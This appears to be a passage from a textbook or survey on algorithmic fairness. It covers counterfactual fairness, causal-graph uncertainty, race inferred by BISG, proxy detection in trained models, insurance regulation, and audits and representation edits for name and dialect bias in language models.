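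The theorem does not show how much a fair policy loses, and a policy can be dominated by a trivial margin. Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the objection is not specific to causal definitions. More fundamentally, u depends only on who is admitted and who graduates. Someone may also care whether race affected the decision, even if ignoring that concern would produce a better class. The policies preferred under u generally use a different threshold for each race, which that person may find unacceptable and the law may forbid. The theorem is a good reason to check who gains and loses from a fairness constraint, but it cannot show that only outcomes matter.

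Under counterfactual fairness, the simulated college had to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of race or test score. Blocking only the path race → opportunities → test score → decision had the same effect.

The argument starts from the combination of race and score with the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires applicants with that combination to have the same chance, on average, if their race were different along the blocked path. If their scores could then have taken any value, the highest chance must equal an average of the chances given to the other group, and an average can equal the maximum only if every chance in it does. Everyone in the other group therefore has the highest chance, and applying the same argument to that group shows that everyone else does too. If the committee also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select by age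 but still not by score.

The college can avoid the lottery by requiring fairness only on average across broader groups of applicants, although its policy will usually still be dominated. It can also avoid the lottery if a change of race would shift everyone's score by the same amount, c, because it could then set thresholds that differ by c. Additive models such as X = A + U assume a shift of this kind, and fairadapt's assumption that people keep their ranks has a similar effect. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such regular shifts are rare, because race probably affects test scores in complicated ways that vary from person to person. If they are right, the methods that seem to preserve useful information from test scores do so by assuming that much of this variation doesn't exist.

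## When the causal graph is uncertain or the attribute is not recorded

A real lender has to work out which of its variables the protected attribute affects, and a mistake can reverse the conclusion about whether its model is fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues did not face this problem with their simulated college, because they wrote the equations that determined how race affected test scores.

Suppose a lender gives applicants from the east of a city a risk score of 30 and applicants from the west a score of 20. Half the applicants live on each side. Followers of a certain religion (A = 1) make up 80 percent of the applicants in the east and 20 percent in the west, so followers average 28 and everyone else averages 22. Followers may move east to be near their place of worship, or people who grow up in the east may tend to adopt the religion.

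| | Religion affects neighbourhood | Neighbourhood affects religion |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | A → P → Ŷ | A ← P → Ŷ |
| Role of neighbourhood | Mediator | Confounder |
| Effect of religion on the average score | 6 points | 0 |
| Is the score counterfactually fair? | No | Yes |

Both graphs fit the lender's data perfectly. In the first, if a follower from the east had not been a follower, she would have lived in the west with a probability of at least 75 percent, and her score would then have been lower. In the second, a different religion would not have changed her neighbourhood or her score.

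### What data can test

Both graphs make the same testable prediction, that religion and score are unrelated within each side of the city.

Graphs that imply the same independences form a *Markov equivalence class*, and data on the same variables cannot generally distinguish them.

An extra variable can therefore help show which way the effect runs. Suppose the city allocates some flats by lottery. If religion affects neighbourhood, then neighbourhood is a collider (lottery → P ← A), and the lottery results should be unrelated to religion. If neighbourhood affects religion, people who won flats in the east should be more likely to follow the religion. Dates can also help rule out a direction, since a conversion that came after a move cannot have caused it.

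Hidden common causes are harder to rule out. Family background could influence both religion and neighbourhood, producing the same association without any arrow between them.

### Fairness under several models

A developer with a few plausible causal models can try to make her predictor fair under all of them. Chris Russell and colleagues proposed this in 2017, with a tolerance ε for how much a prediction may change when the attribute changes.

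The tolerance matters because exact fairness under several models may force the predictor to be constant. Suppose one expert thinks that a test gives members of one group 1 undeserved point, and another thinks it gives them 3. To be exactly fair, a linear predictor must be a function of X − A under the first model and of X − 3A under the second. Only a constant satisfies both. But changing A changes X − 2A by 1 point under either model, so X − 2A is acceptable if ε is 1.

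Zuo and colleagues take a similar approach to a whole equivalence class of causal graphs. They look for features that the attribute does not affect in any graph in the class, and train the predictor on those alone. The lender in the religion example would have to exclude neighbourhood from its model.

### Sensitivity to hidden causes

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) measures how much unfairness hidden confounding would introduce into a predictor that is fair under the analyst's own graph. In the first example, which uses the law-school survey, race affects earlier grades and the entrance-exam score, and grades also affect the exam score. The analyst assumes that nothing else links grades and the exam score, computes each student's error terms and trains a predictor on them. The sensitivity analysis then supposes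 that a hidden cause gives the error terms a correlation p.

1. Refit the equations with p fixed at the chosen value.
2. Use them to compute the grades and exam score that each student would have had if her race had been different.
3. Recompute her error terms with the original equations, and feed them to the predictor.
4. Average the squared difference between the new and old predictions.

The analyst can raise p until the unfairness becomes unacceptable, then ask experts whether so strong a correlation is plausible.

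In the law-school data, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, grew slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the initial jump came from a slightly wrong model and the final rise from numerical instability. They found the same pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation.

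The fair predictor had lower unfairness scores than ordinary predictors in both datasets. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers scored the ordinary predictors by their distance from the fair predictor rather than by how much their own outputs changed with race.

The analysis covers only hidden causes that link the features to one another. If the equations are linear without interactions and nothing confounds race, such causes cannot make the predictor unfair, because the counterfactual features depend only on the total effect of race on each feature, which a regression on race estimates correctly. Mistakes about the links between the attribute and the features, as in the religion example, are more worrying.

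When no single model is defensible, the analyst can report bounds. In the earlier recanting-witness example, the two models that fitted the same data happen to give the lowest and highest effects consistent with it. The effect of race through neighbourhood alone is between a decrease of 30 percentage points and an increase of 2. A range like this may be too wide to settle a case, but it does not depend on a guess about who would have lived where.

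### Graphs learned from data

*Causal discovery* algorithms search for the graphs that best fit a dataset. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, too many to compare by hand. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) measure how much a fairness verdict depends on the graph that the algorithm finds. They resample the training data many times, run the algorithm on each resample and list every graph in the resulting equivalence classes. For each graph, they fit equations, generate a counterfactual version of each test record and count the predictions that change.

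The first test used 1,000 simulated people and a logistic regression that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from two features, X₁ and X₂. The table gives the share of negative predictions that become positive when A changes from 0 to 1, with 95 percent intervals across the graphs.

| Restriction on the graphs | Predictions that change | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0 to 60.0% |
| Neither feature may affect A | 57.9% | 50.0 to 66.7% |
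| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 18.4% | 0 to 59.2% |

An analyst who allows A to affect both features finds strong evidence of discrimination, but one who rules out an arrow from A to X₁ finds almost none. Both analysts get narrow intervals. Each interval measures agreement among the graphs that satisfy the analyst's assumptions, so it can be narrow even when an assumption is false.

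On the Florida reoffending data, 100 resamples produced 57 different equivalence classes of graphs without restrictions, and 29 when race, age and sex had to come before the other variables. With those restrictions, changing a defendant's race from White to Black turned between 26.5 and 42.2 percent of "will not reoffend" predictions into "will reoffend", depending on the type of classifier. For each type, the percentage varied by only a few points across graphs. In census data on income, however, evidence of unfairness to women was inconclusive until restrictions were added, and then it was strong.

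Valério and colleagues assume no hidden common causes and fit linear equations in their tests on real data, so their intervals understate the total uncertainty.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

Analysts can use these methods only if they have a record of the protected attribute. US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race except for mortgages, so auditors often infer it. The standard method, *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), combines a person's surname, s, with the area where she lives, g. The probability that she belongs to racial group r is

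P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ_r′ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′).

Suppose that 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are White. Of every 100,000 Black people in the country, 30 live in her area, compared with 5 of every 100,000 White people. Multiplying each surname share by the matching area rate gives 0.4 × 30 = 12 for Black and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for White, so the probability that she is Black is 12/15, or 80 percent. A newer version of the method adds first names. If hers is twice as common among White people as among Black people, the ratio becomes 12 to 6 and the probability falls to 67 percent.

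The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated within a racial group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that relatives who share a surname often live near each other, which violates this assumption.

### Why inferred race distorts disparities

Even correct probabilities of each person's race can give the wrong gap between groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why with examples of two neighbourhoods. Suppose the rich neighbourhood has 70 White and 30 Black loan applicants, and the poor one has 30 White and 70 Black. An auditor who knows only where applicants live can assign each one the more likely race, or she can count each one in fractions, so that someone from the rich neighbourhood is 0.7 of a White applicant and 0.3 of a Black one.

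The first two policies in the table are based on those examples, and the third is more extreme. The gap is the White approval rate minus the Black rate, in percentage points.

| Lender's policy | True gap | Using the likelier race | Using fractions | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone from the rich neighbourhood and nobody else | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Rich: approve 70% of White and 80% of Black applicants. Poor: 20% and 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 | −14 to 94 |
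| Approve every White and no Black applicant | 100 | 40 | 16 | −20 to 100 |

With the first lender, an auditor who assigns each applicant the more likely race counts 30 approved Black applicants as White and 30 rejected White applicants as Black, which exaggerates the gap. Counting each applicant as a fraction of each race gives the right answer because race makes no difference to approval within a neighbourhood.

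Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the fraction method misestimates group a's approval rate by

−E[Cov(1[A = a], D | P)] / P(A = a),

where D is the lender's decision, P is the neighbourhood and 1[A = a] is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The method understates the gap if the lender favours White applicants over their Black neighbours, and overstates it if the lender does the reverse. It can therefore hide most of the gap when a lender discriminates openly by race, as in the third row.

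One study compared methods of estimating racial gaps on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. Assigning each person a single race based on their census tract overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while counting each person fractionally across races understated them. Raising the probability required to assign a single race made the overstatement worse. Raising it from 50 to 90 percent also increased the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5 to 63 percent.

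Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show that the true gap generally cannot be identified when one dataset links the proxy to race and another links the proxy to the outcome. They calculate the range of gaps consistent with both datasets, and the last column of the table gives this range for each of the three lenders. For the lender who discriminates most, the auditor cannot rule out that Black applicants have the advantage.

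Regressions have similar problems. Xin and colleagues tested them on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who reported their own race, matched to average car-insurance premiums for their zip code, age and sex. The version of BISG that includes first names labelled 32 percent of the Black voters as White. Mixing the groups like this should alone have shrunk the estimated gap between Black and White drivers from $2.66 to $1.71 a month. The regression on inferred race instead gave $3.42, because both the labelling errors and the premiums were related to neighbourhood.

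The estimated gap was still too large, at $2.27 instead of $1.74, after controls for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment. Overestimation is more likely with these premiums than with real individual prices because they could not differ between Black and White neighbours of the same age and sex.

### How regulators use inferred race

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in several cases against car lenders, starting with one in 2013 that cost Ally $98 million. Critics objected that the method exaggerated disparities.

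A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers from discriminating unfairly through external consumer data or algorithms. The state regulator's 2023 proposal, which Xin and colleagues still described as a draft in March 2026, would have life insurers test themselves every year.

1. Infer each applicant's race from her first name, surname and address.
2. Regress approvals and premiums on inferred race, with controls for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
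3. Investigate further if a racial difference is statistically significant and exceeds 5 percentage points for approvals or 5 percent of the average premium.
4. Fit the model with and without race, and treat any non-traditional variable whose coefficient shifts as a possible source of unfair discrimination.

The last step tests for the shift onto proxies that occurs when a model omits race. In 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, proposed controlling for the model's own output as well. This would make the test far weaker, because if a premium follows directly from the model's output, no racial difference will remain after controlling for it, however much the model relies on proxies.

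New York's regulator gives insurers more freedom. In a July 2024 circular letter, it encourages them to measure disparities and allows them to infer group membership by accepted statistical methods. It does not prescribe a test or expect insurers to collect extra data on race.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that the usual standard errors make fairness tests of pricing unreliable. They used quotes that 34 Illinois car insurers gave for one standard driver in 923 zip codes. They compared minority zip codes, where at least half the residents were non-White, with the rest, so they did not have to infer individuals' race. After they controlled for insurance losses in each zip code and for location in Chicago, every insurer charged more in the minority zip codes, by $34 to $158 a year. The largest difference they treated as acceptable, based on Colorado's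 5 percent tolerance, was $18.51.

For the proxy test, they checked whether the coefficient on insurance losses shifted when the regression included the minority indicator. Under the usual formula, the shift was not significant for any insurer. Under their corrected formula, it was significant for all 34, and for 16 of them it exceeded 10 percent. The usual formula treats the two coefficients as independent, but both regressions use the same prices, so much of the error cancels when one coefficient is subtracted from the other. For Farmers Automobile, a shift of 22 percent was 1.07 standard errors under the usual formula and 12.59 under the corrected one.

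The direction of this correction is more certain than its size, because Huang and Hooker inconsistently use residuals in their formula for a single coefficient but raw prices in their formula for the shift. A shift also does not prove that insurers used the loss data as a proxy for race. The loss data combine all insurers and date from 2012 to 2014, so they may miss real differences in risk that the minority indicator picks up.

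### Methods that do not label individuals

*Quantification* estimates a group's share of a sample without having to label each person correctly. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) applies it to fairness. Suppose a classifier labels 80 percent of a group's members and 30 percent of other people as members. If it labels 40 percent of a lender's approved applicants as members, the group's true share is 20 percent, since 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.4. Repeating this for rejected applicants makes it possible to compute approval rates by group.

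This correction assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same among approved and rejected applicants, which may not be true. If Black applicants from mostly White areas are more likely to get loans, and the classifier tends to label them White, it will miss a larger share of Black applicants among the approved than among the rejected.

*Interventional Fairness with Indirect Knowledge of Unobserved Protected Attributes* (2021) uses complaints about a model to find proxies for an unrecorded protected attribute. Suppose race affects both first names and zip codes, and everyone who complains about a hiring model is Black. Names and zip codes are then associated among all applicants, but not among the complainants, who all have the same race. The paper's algorithm looks for pairs of features that stay associated in the full data whatever else it conditions on, but become independent among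 the complaints, and treats both features as proxies. A developer can then protect the proxies in place of the missing attribute.

The method requires the complaints to come from a single marginalised group. It also fails for a pair of features if people relied on both when flagging decisions, because the complaint is then a collider that links them. With few complaints, a statistical test may miss a real association, and the algorithm could then misclassify ordinary features as proxies.

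Another option is to record the attribute but keep it from the decision-maker. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation has suggested that trusted third parties hold demographic data and help run the tests, so that an insurer would not see its customers' race. Even a modest sample with recorded race would let an auditor check whether a lender treats neighbours of different races alike, and so whether the fraction method overstates or understates the gap.

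## Finding proxies in a trained model

An auditor who has recorded race for even a modest sample can also search the model itself for proxies. This search examines how the model uses its inputs, so she does not need a causal graph of how race affects neighbourhoods and credit files. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) devised a test for this in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*. It flags a component of the model, such as one condition in a decision tree, if the component is associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output.

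### Association and influence

Let P be the value that a component takes for a given person. Its association with A is

1 − [H(P | A) + H(A | P)] / H(P, A).

H is entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. H(P | A) is the uncertainty about P that remains once A is known, and H(P, A) is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 1 if P and A each determine the other, and 0 if they are independent.

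The component's influence is

P(Ŷ(X, P) ≠ Ŷ(X, P′)),

where P′ is the component's value for another person chosen at random. It is the probability that swapping in someone else's value changes the output while the rest of the model still uses the applicant's own features.

This example adapts one of theirs. A city has four equally populated zip codes. All the White loan applicants live in w₁ and w₂, and all the Black applicants live in b₁ and b₂. Half the applicants in each zip code are keen to borrow.

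| Bank's rule | Component | Association with race | Influence | Racial gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve w₁ and w₂ | Lives in w₁ or w₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 100 points |
| Approve w₁ and b₁ | Lives in w₁ or b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Approve keen applicants in w₁ and w₂, and the others in b₁ and b₂ | Lives in w₁ or w₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Look up the zip code, then approve keen applicants everywhere | Lives in w₁ or w₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

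A test for influence alone would wrongly flag the rule that approves w₁ and b₁, although the component reveals nothing about race. Testing only for association would wrongly flag the last rule, which looks up the zip code and then ignores it. Under the third rule, the bank offers loans to Black applicants who probably don't want them, so the approval rates match and a check for demographic parity misses the discrimination.

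Real proxies score far below 1. If 80 percent of White applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants lived in w₁ or w₂, the association would be only 0.16, so an auditor has to set a low threshold.

Whether a model counts as using a proxy also depends on how the programmer wrote it. Suppose a model approves applicants whose recorded race differs from the race their neighbourhood suggests, and neighbourhood identifies race perfectly. This model uses race. If we then replace the race entry with the neighbourhood's prediction of it, a proxy has taken the place of race, and under a sensible definition this should still count as proxy use. But the model now compares neighbourhood with itself and refuses everyone, so its output no longer depends on any input. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy all the natural requirements, so theirs examines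 the program's components. As a result, a dishonest developer can rewrite a program to hide a proxy.

### Search and repair

The search calculates both measures for every expression in the program and lists the expressions that exceed both thresholds. A person then decides whether each use is acceptable, for example as a business necessity. If a use is unacceptable, the repair procedure tries replacing the expression, or one near it, with a constant. It keeps whichever replacement loses the least accuracy while bringing either measure below its threshold, then searches again. A repair always exists because a constant carries no information about anyone.

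*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper by the same team, proves that the search finds every case that meets the definition. It assumes that the model's operator cooperates and supplies accurate data.

The researchers trained a decision tree to predict high incomes from about 48,000 census records, leaving gender out. The tree's root condition tested relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The repair kept that condition and replaced one further down about years of education. This reduced the influence of relationship status enough for the tree to pass, but it shows that the most accurate repair may delete a defensible component and leave the obvious proxy in place.

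They also examined the promotion rule in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about 118 firefighters. The whole rule had an association with race of 0.044, while its parts for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. In a third dataset, of 125 Japanese credit applications, a decision tree trained without gender had an association with gender of 0.005, but its first condition, joblessness, had one of 0.020. A component can therefore be more closely tied to a group than the final decision, though with so few people, these small differences are weak evidence.

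### When weak proxies combine

A model can identify a group from many features that each reveal little. Suppose a lender records fifteen yes-or-no features, each of which indicates the applicant's gender correctly 70 percent of the time, and the features are independent within each gender. The majority of them indicates the right gender 95 percent of the time. If the lender refuses everyone whom the majority marks as a woman, a single feature has an association of 0.06 with gender and an influence of 0.03 on the decision, compared with 0.55 and 0.50 for the majority vote.

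The search by Datta and colleagues would find this proxy if the model added the features together in one expression, because it tests groups of terms within a sum. It would miss the proxy if the same information were spread across separate branches of a tree. Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical, since fifteen features have 32,767 combinations. The implementation covered linear models, decision trees, random forests and rule lists, but not deep neural networks, where almost every component mixes many features.

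### A regulator with limited access

A bank may refuse to show anyone its model's code. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, imagine a regulator who can submit applications to the model and see the decisions. She also knows every input and how the bank computes it. She needs to know this because a bank could round each salary and hide gender in the last digit, recording 87,325 as 87,320 for a man and 87,321 for a woman.

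The regulator decides which inputs to allow despite their association with a protected attribute, as a sceptic does with resolving variables. She then makes two checks. One is that the other inputs reveal almost nothing more about the attribute:

|P(A = a | allowed inputs) − P(A = a | allowed and other inputs)| / sd(A) < ε,

where sd(A) is the attribute's standard deviation and ε is her tolerance. If half the applicants with a certain salary are women, but 80 percent of those who also follow certain bloggers are, the left-hand side is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. This check considers only association, so it would also reject an input that the model ignores.

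The other check requires that changing the attribute while holding the allowed inputs fixed never changes a decision. A model that passes this check can fail it when another input is allowed. Suppose women have low salaries and low impulsivity, men have high values of both, and the bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. The bank approves everyone, so the model passes if no inputs are allowed. But if the regulator allows salary, the check holds it fixed. Changing a woman's gender then raises her impulsivity but leaves her salary low, so the bank refuses her.

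Certifying that changing a protected attribute alone never changes a model's decision is co-NP-complete, so every known method can take impractically long in the worst case. Suppose a bank approves all men but approves women only if a complicated logical formula is true of their other features. The model is fair in this sense only if the formula is true for every combination of those features, and 1,000 yes-or-no features have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

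Checking one applicant is easy because the regulator only has to try the few possible values of the protected attributes, so she can test a random sample. If she checks 3,000 applicants and finds no changed decisions, she can be 95 percent confident that the problem affects fewer than about one applicant in 1,000. Chockler and Halpern expect machine learning to make the search for proxies manageable, but they leave the proof to later work. They also worry that a bank with better software could exploit associations that the regulator's software misses.

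### Why flipping the attribute misses proxies

The regulator needs the separate check for proxies because changing an applicant's recorded religion does not change which holidays they have celebrated on social media. The table compares three ways to measure the racial difference in the bank's score, Ŷ = P + M (neighbourhood disadvantage plus payment trouble), assuming the background factors U_P and U_M have the same distribution.

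| Test | What stays fixed | Average difference in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the race entry | All other inputs | 0 |
| Match applicants of different races | Credit file | 0.5 |
| Change race in the causal model | Background factors | 2 |

Matching detects part of the influence of neighbourhood but understates the 1-point effect of using neighbourhood directly, because people with A = 1 who have the same credit files as the other group tend to come from less disadvantaged neighbourhoods than the rest of their group.

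A fair model can also fail the flip test. In the red-car example, the counterfactually fair prediction was X − 2A, which subtracts the effect of race on the choice of car. Flipping A while holding the car fixed changes this prediction by 2 points. The unfair model, X/2, passes because race is not one of its inputs.

### Two audits of trained scorers

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, presents an audit that needs only two queries per decision. It scores an applicant, changes her "protected proxies" to the values of an advantaged group, and scores her again. In the experiments, however, these proxies are the entries for sex, race and age themselves, so the audit measures the direct effect of those entries. It would find nothing in a hiring model that leaves them out.

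Barach tested it on a logistic regression trained on census incomes, with a high income standing in for advancing to the next stage of hiring. Neutralising the entries changed 8.0 percent of 14,653 decisions. Only 0.9 percent were rejections that turned into advances. Reviewers who checked the 5 percent of decisions with the largest score changes would find 55 percent of these harmed applicants, compared with 6 percent if they chose cases by group membership. This would save them a lot of work, provided they are looking for the direct effect.

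Correcting all the changed decisions raised women's rate of advancing from 0.078 to 0.449 times men's. But the remaining 7.1 percent of decisions went from advance to reject, so the correction would cut the overall rate of advancing from 12.8 to about 6.6 percent, and much of the improvement must come from rejecting more people. The ratio is still below the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes this shortfall to education and working hours, since both are associated with the protected attributes.

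In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) match each real loan applicant with the person in the other group who has the same recorded label and the most similar finances, such as income and debt. The auditor then counts how often the model gives the two people different predictions. Neighbourhood and other proxies can differ within a pair, so this count can reflect their influence.

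On 1,000 German credit records, an ordinary neural network gave at least 24 percent of men and women a different prediction from their match. Three methods designed to equalise error rates gave both people the same prediction in about 90 percent of pairs, but the features contributed differently to each person's prediction. Comparing these contributions requires access to the network's gradients, so an auditor cannot do it with queries alone. The contributions may also differ because of remaining differences between the two people.

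Popoola and Sheppard do not claim that a match shows what would have happened to the same applicant in another group. Their flip rate lacks a baseline, because two similar men may also get different predictions. An auditor could supply one by also matching each applicant to someone in the same group and comparing the two rates. Matching on the label is a further problem if the label is a lender's past decision, since it would pair a woman whom a prejudiced lender refused with a less creditworthy man.

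### Names in current language models

Language models process whole applications, so a proxy can be a name, a hobby or a turn of phrase. Audits that randomly assign names to applications identify the effect of the name on the model's decision, as résumé experiments do for human employers.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended interviews for White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black-sounding ones. Every later model either showed no significant difference or favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points.

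Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage with 40,726 requests. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, they ruled out a penalty for Black-sounding names of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four candidates, while being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places.

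These models also detected obvious tests. They always tied candidates who differed only in name, but they did the same for candidates who differed only in a hobby. The ties therefore provide no evidence about race, and the useful evidence comes from rankings in which the candidates' qualifications also varied.

A model that passes a simple test may fail a more realistic one. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that instructions against bias worked when the prompt contained little else. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or telling the model to accept only the top 10 percent, produced differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White and female over male candidates. The models' written explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés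 where changing the demographic signal reversed the decision.

### Dialect and résumé details

A model may respond to race even when names have little effect on its output. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that language models described African Americans relatively positively when the text mentioned race, but judged them negatively when only dialect indicated it. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained with human feedback. That training seems to have changed how the models respond to explicit mentions of race more than how they respond to dialect as a proxy.

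Later audits found the same kind of prejudice in more models. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that ten models associated text in African American and Nigerian vernaculars with more negative housing-related adjectives than text with the same meaning in standard American English. Standard Nigerian English sometimes had the opposite effect. Since its speakers share a nationality and race with speakers of the Nigerian vernacular, the models seem to respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to the group it is associated with.

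The size of the effect again depends on the test. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) compared tweets with the same intent in African American and standard English. The bias was worse when the model was given both versions together, and naming the dialects made it worse still. These experiments measure descriptions and associations, so a lender or employer would still need to test how dialect affects its own decisions.

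Résumés contain other clues that remain after anonymisation. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of eight groups, producing 4,000 variants without names. They chose job advertisements that did not require the added languages. The models they tested identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. One model's F1 score for ethnicity (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.972 to 0.130 when the researchers removed all the clues, and languages accounted for nearly all of the drop.

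Across eighteen models, the outcomes favoured résumés with clues associated with Chinese and White men. Asking for an explanation before the decision sometimes increased the disparity. The researchers chose stereotypical clues, so real résumés may reveal less. But the experiment shows that deleting names is not enough to prevent disparities when such clues remain.

A language model can also create a proxy. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) asked models to write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, each paired with 40 names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered nouns. A simple classifier could still reliably predict whether the original name was male or female, because the models had chosen slightly different neutral words. Ethnicity left a much weaker trace. Each profile's qualifications were the same for every name, so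 the name must have caused the difference in wording, although the study did not test whether that difference affected hiring.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) examined nearly a million résumé summaries. They found that changing the name left the facts largely the same but altered the evaluative language, mainly in the most extreme summaries. If an employer hides names from the final decision-maker, a summary written before the name was hidden may therefore still carry the name's influence.

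### Editing the model's representations

If deleting words leaves the proxies in place, a developer can try to remove the information from the model's internal calculations. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, v. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists for texts with White and with Black names, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that separates the two. They did the same for gender. At every layer, they then replaced v with

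v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the text's position along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts with White names average 3 and those with Black names average 1, the edit moves every text to 2 and leaves the rest of its representation unchanged.

In the realistic hiring tests, this edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in four open models, and usually to below 1. It also reduced the effect of a proxy, college affiliation. Without the edit, models favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, over candidates with similar ties to a mostly White one. A college may signal prestige or region as well as race. But the direction came from explicit demographic signals in a separate dataset, so the edit's success suggests that much of the college's influence depended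 on the model's representation of race.

The direction is a component in the sense of Datta and colleagues, because it is associated with race and changing it alters decisions. It can be used to test for proxies spread across thousands of numbers in a neural network. The edit had little effect on general ability in two models, which lost less than half a point on a standard knowledge test, but two others lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

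Dialect may be harder to neutralise. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models favoured standard English when continuing text in African American English. Adjusting their internal representations shifted this tendency more than prompting or further training did. Kondapally and colleagues found that training a model to treat the two dialects alike reduced some stereotypes when it judged tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them side by side.

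Erasing gender from a model's representations also has the same drawback as unawareness. As in the music-school example, the model can no longer correct for a test that is biased against women.
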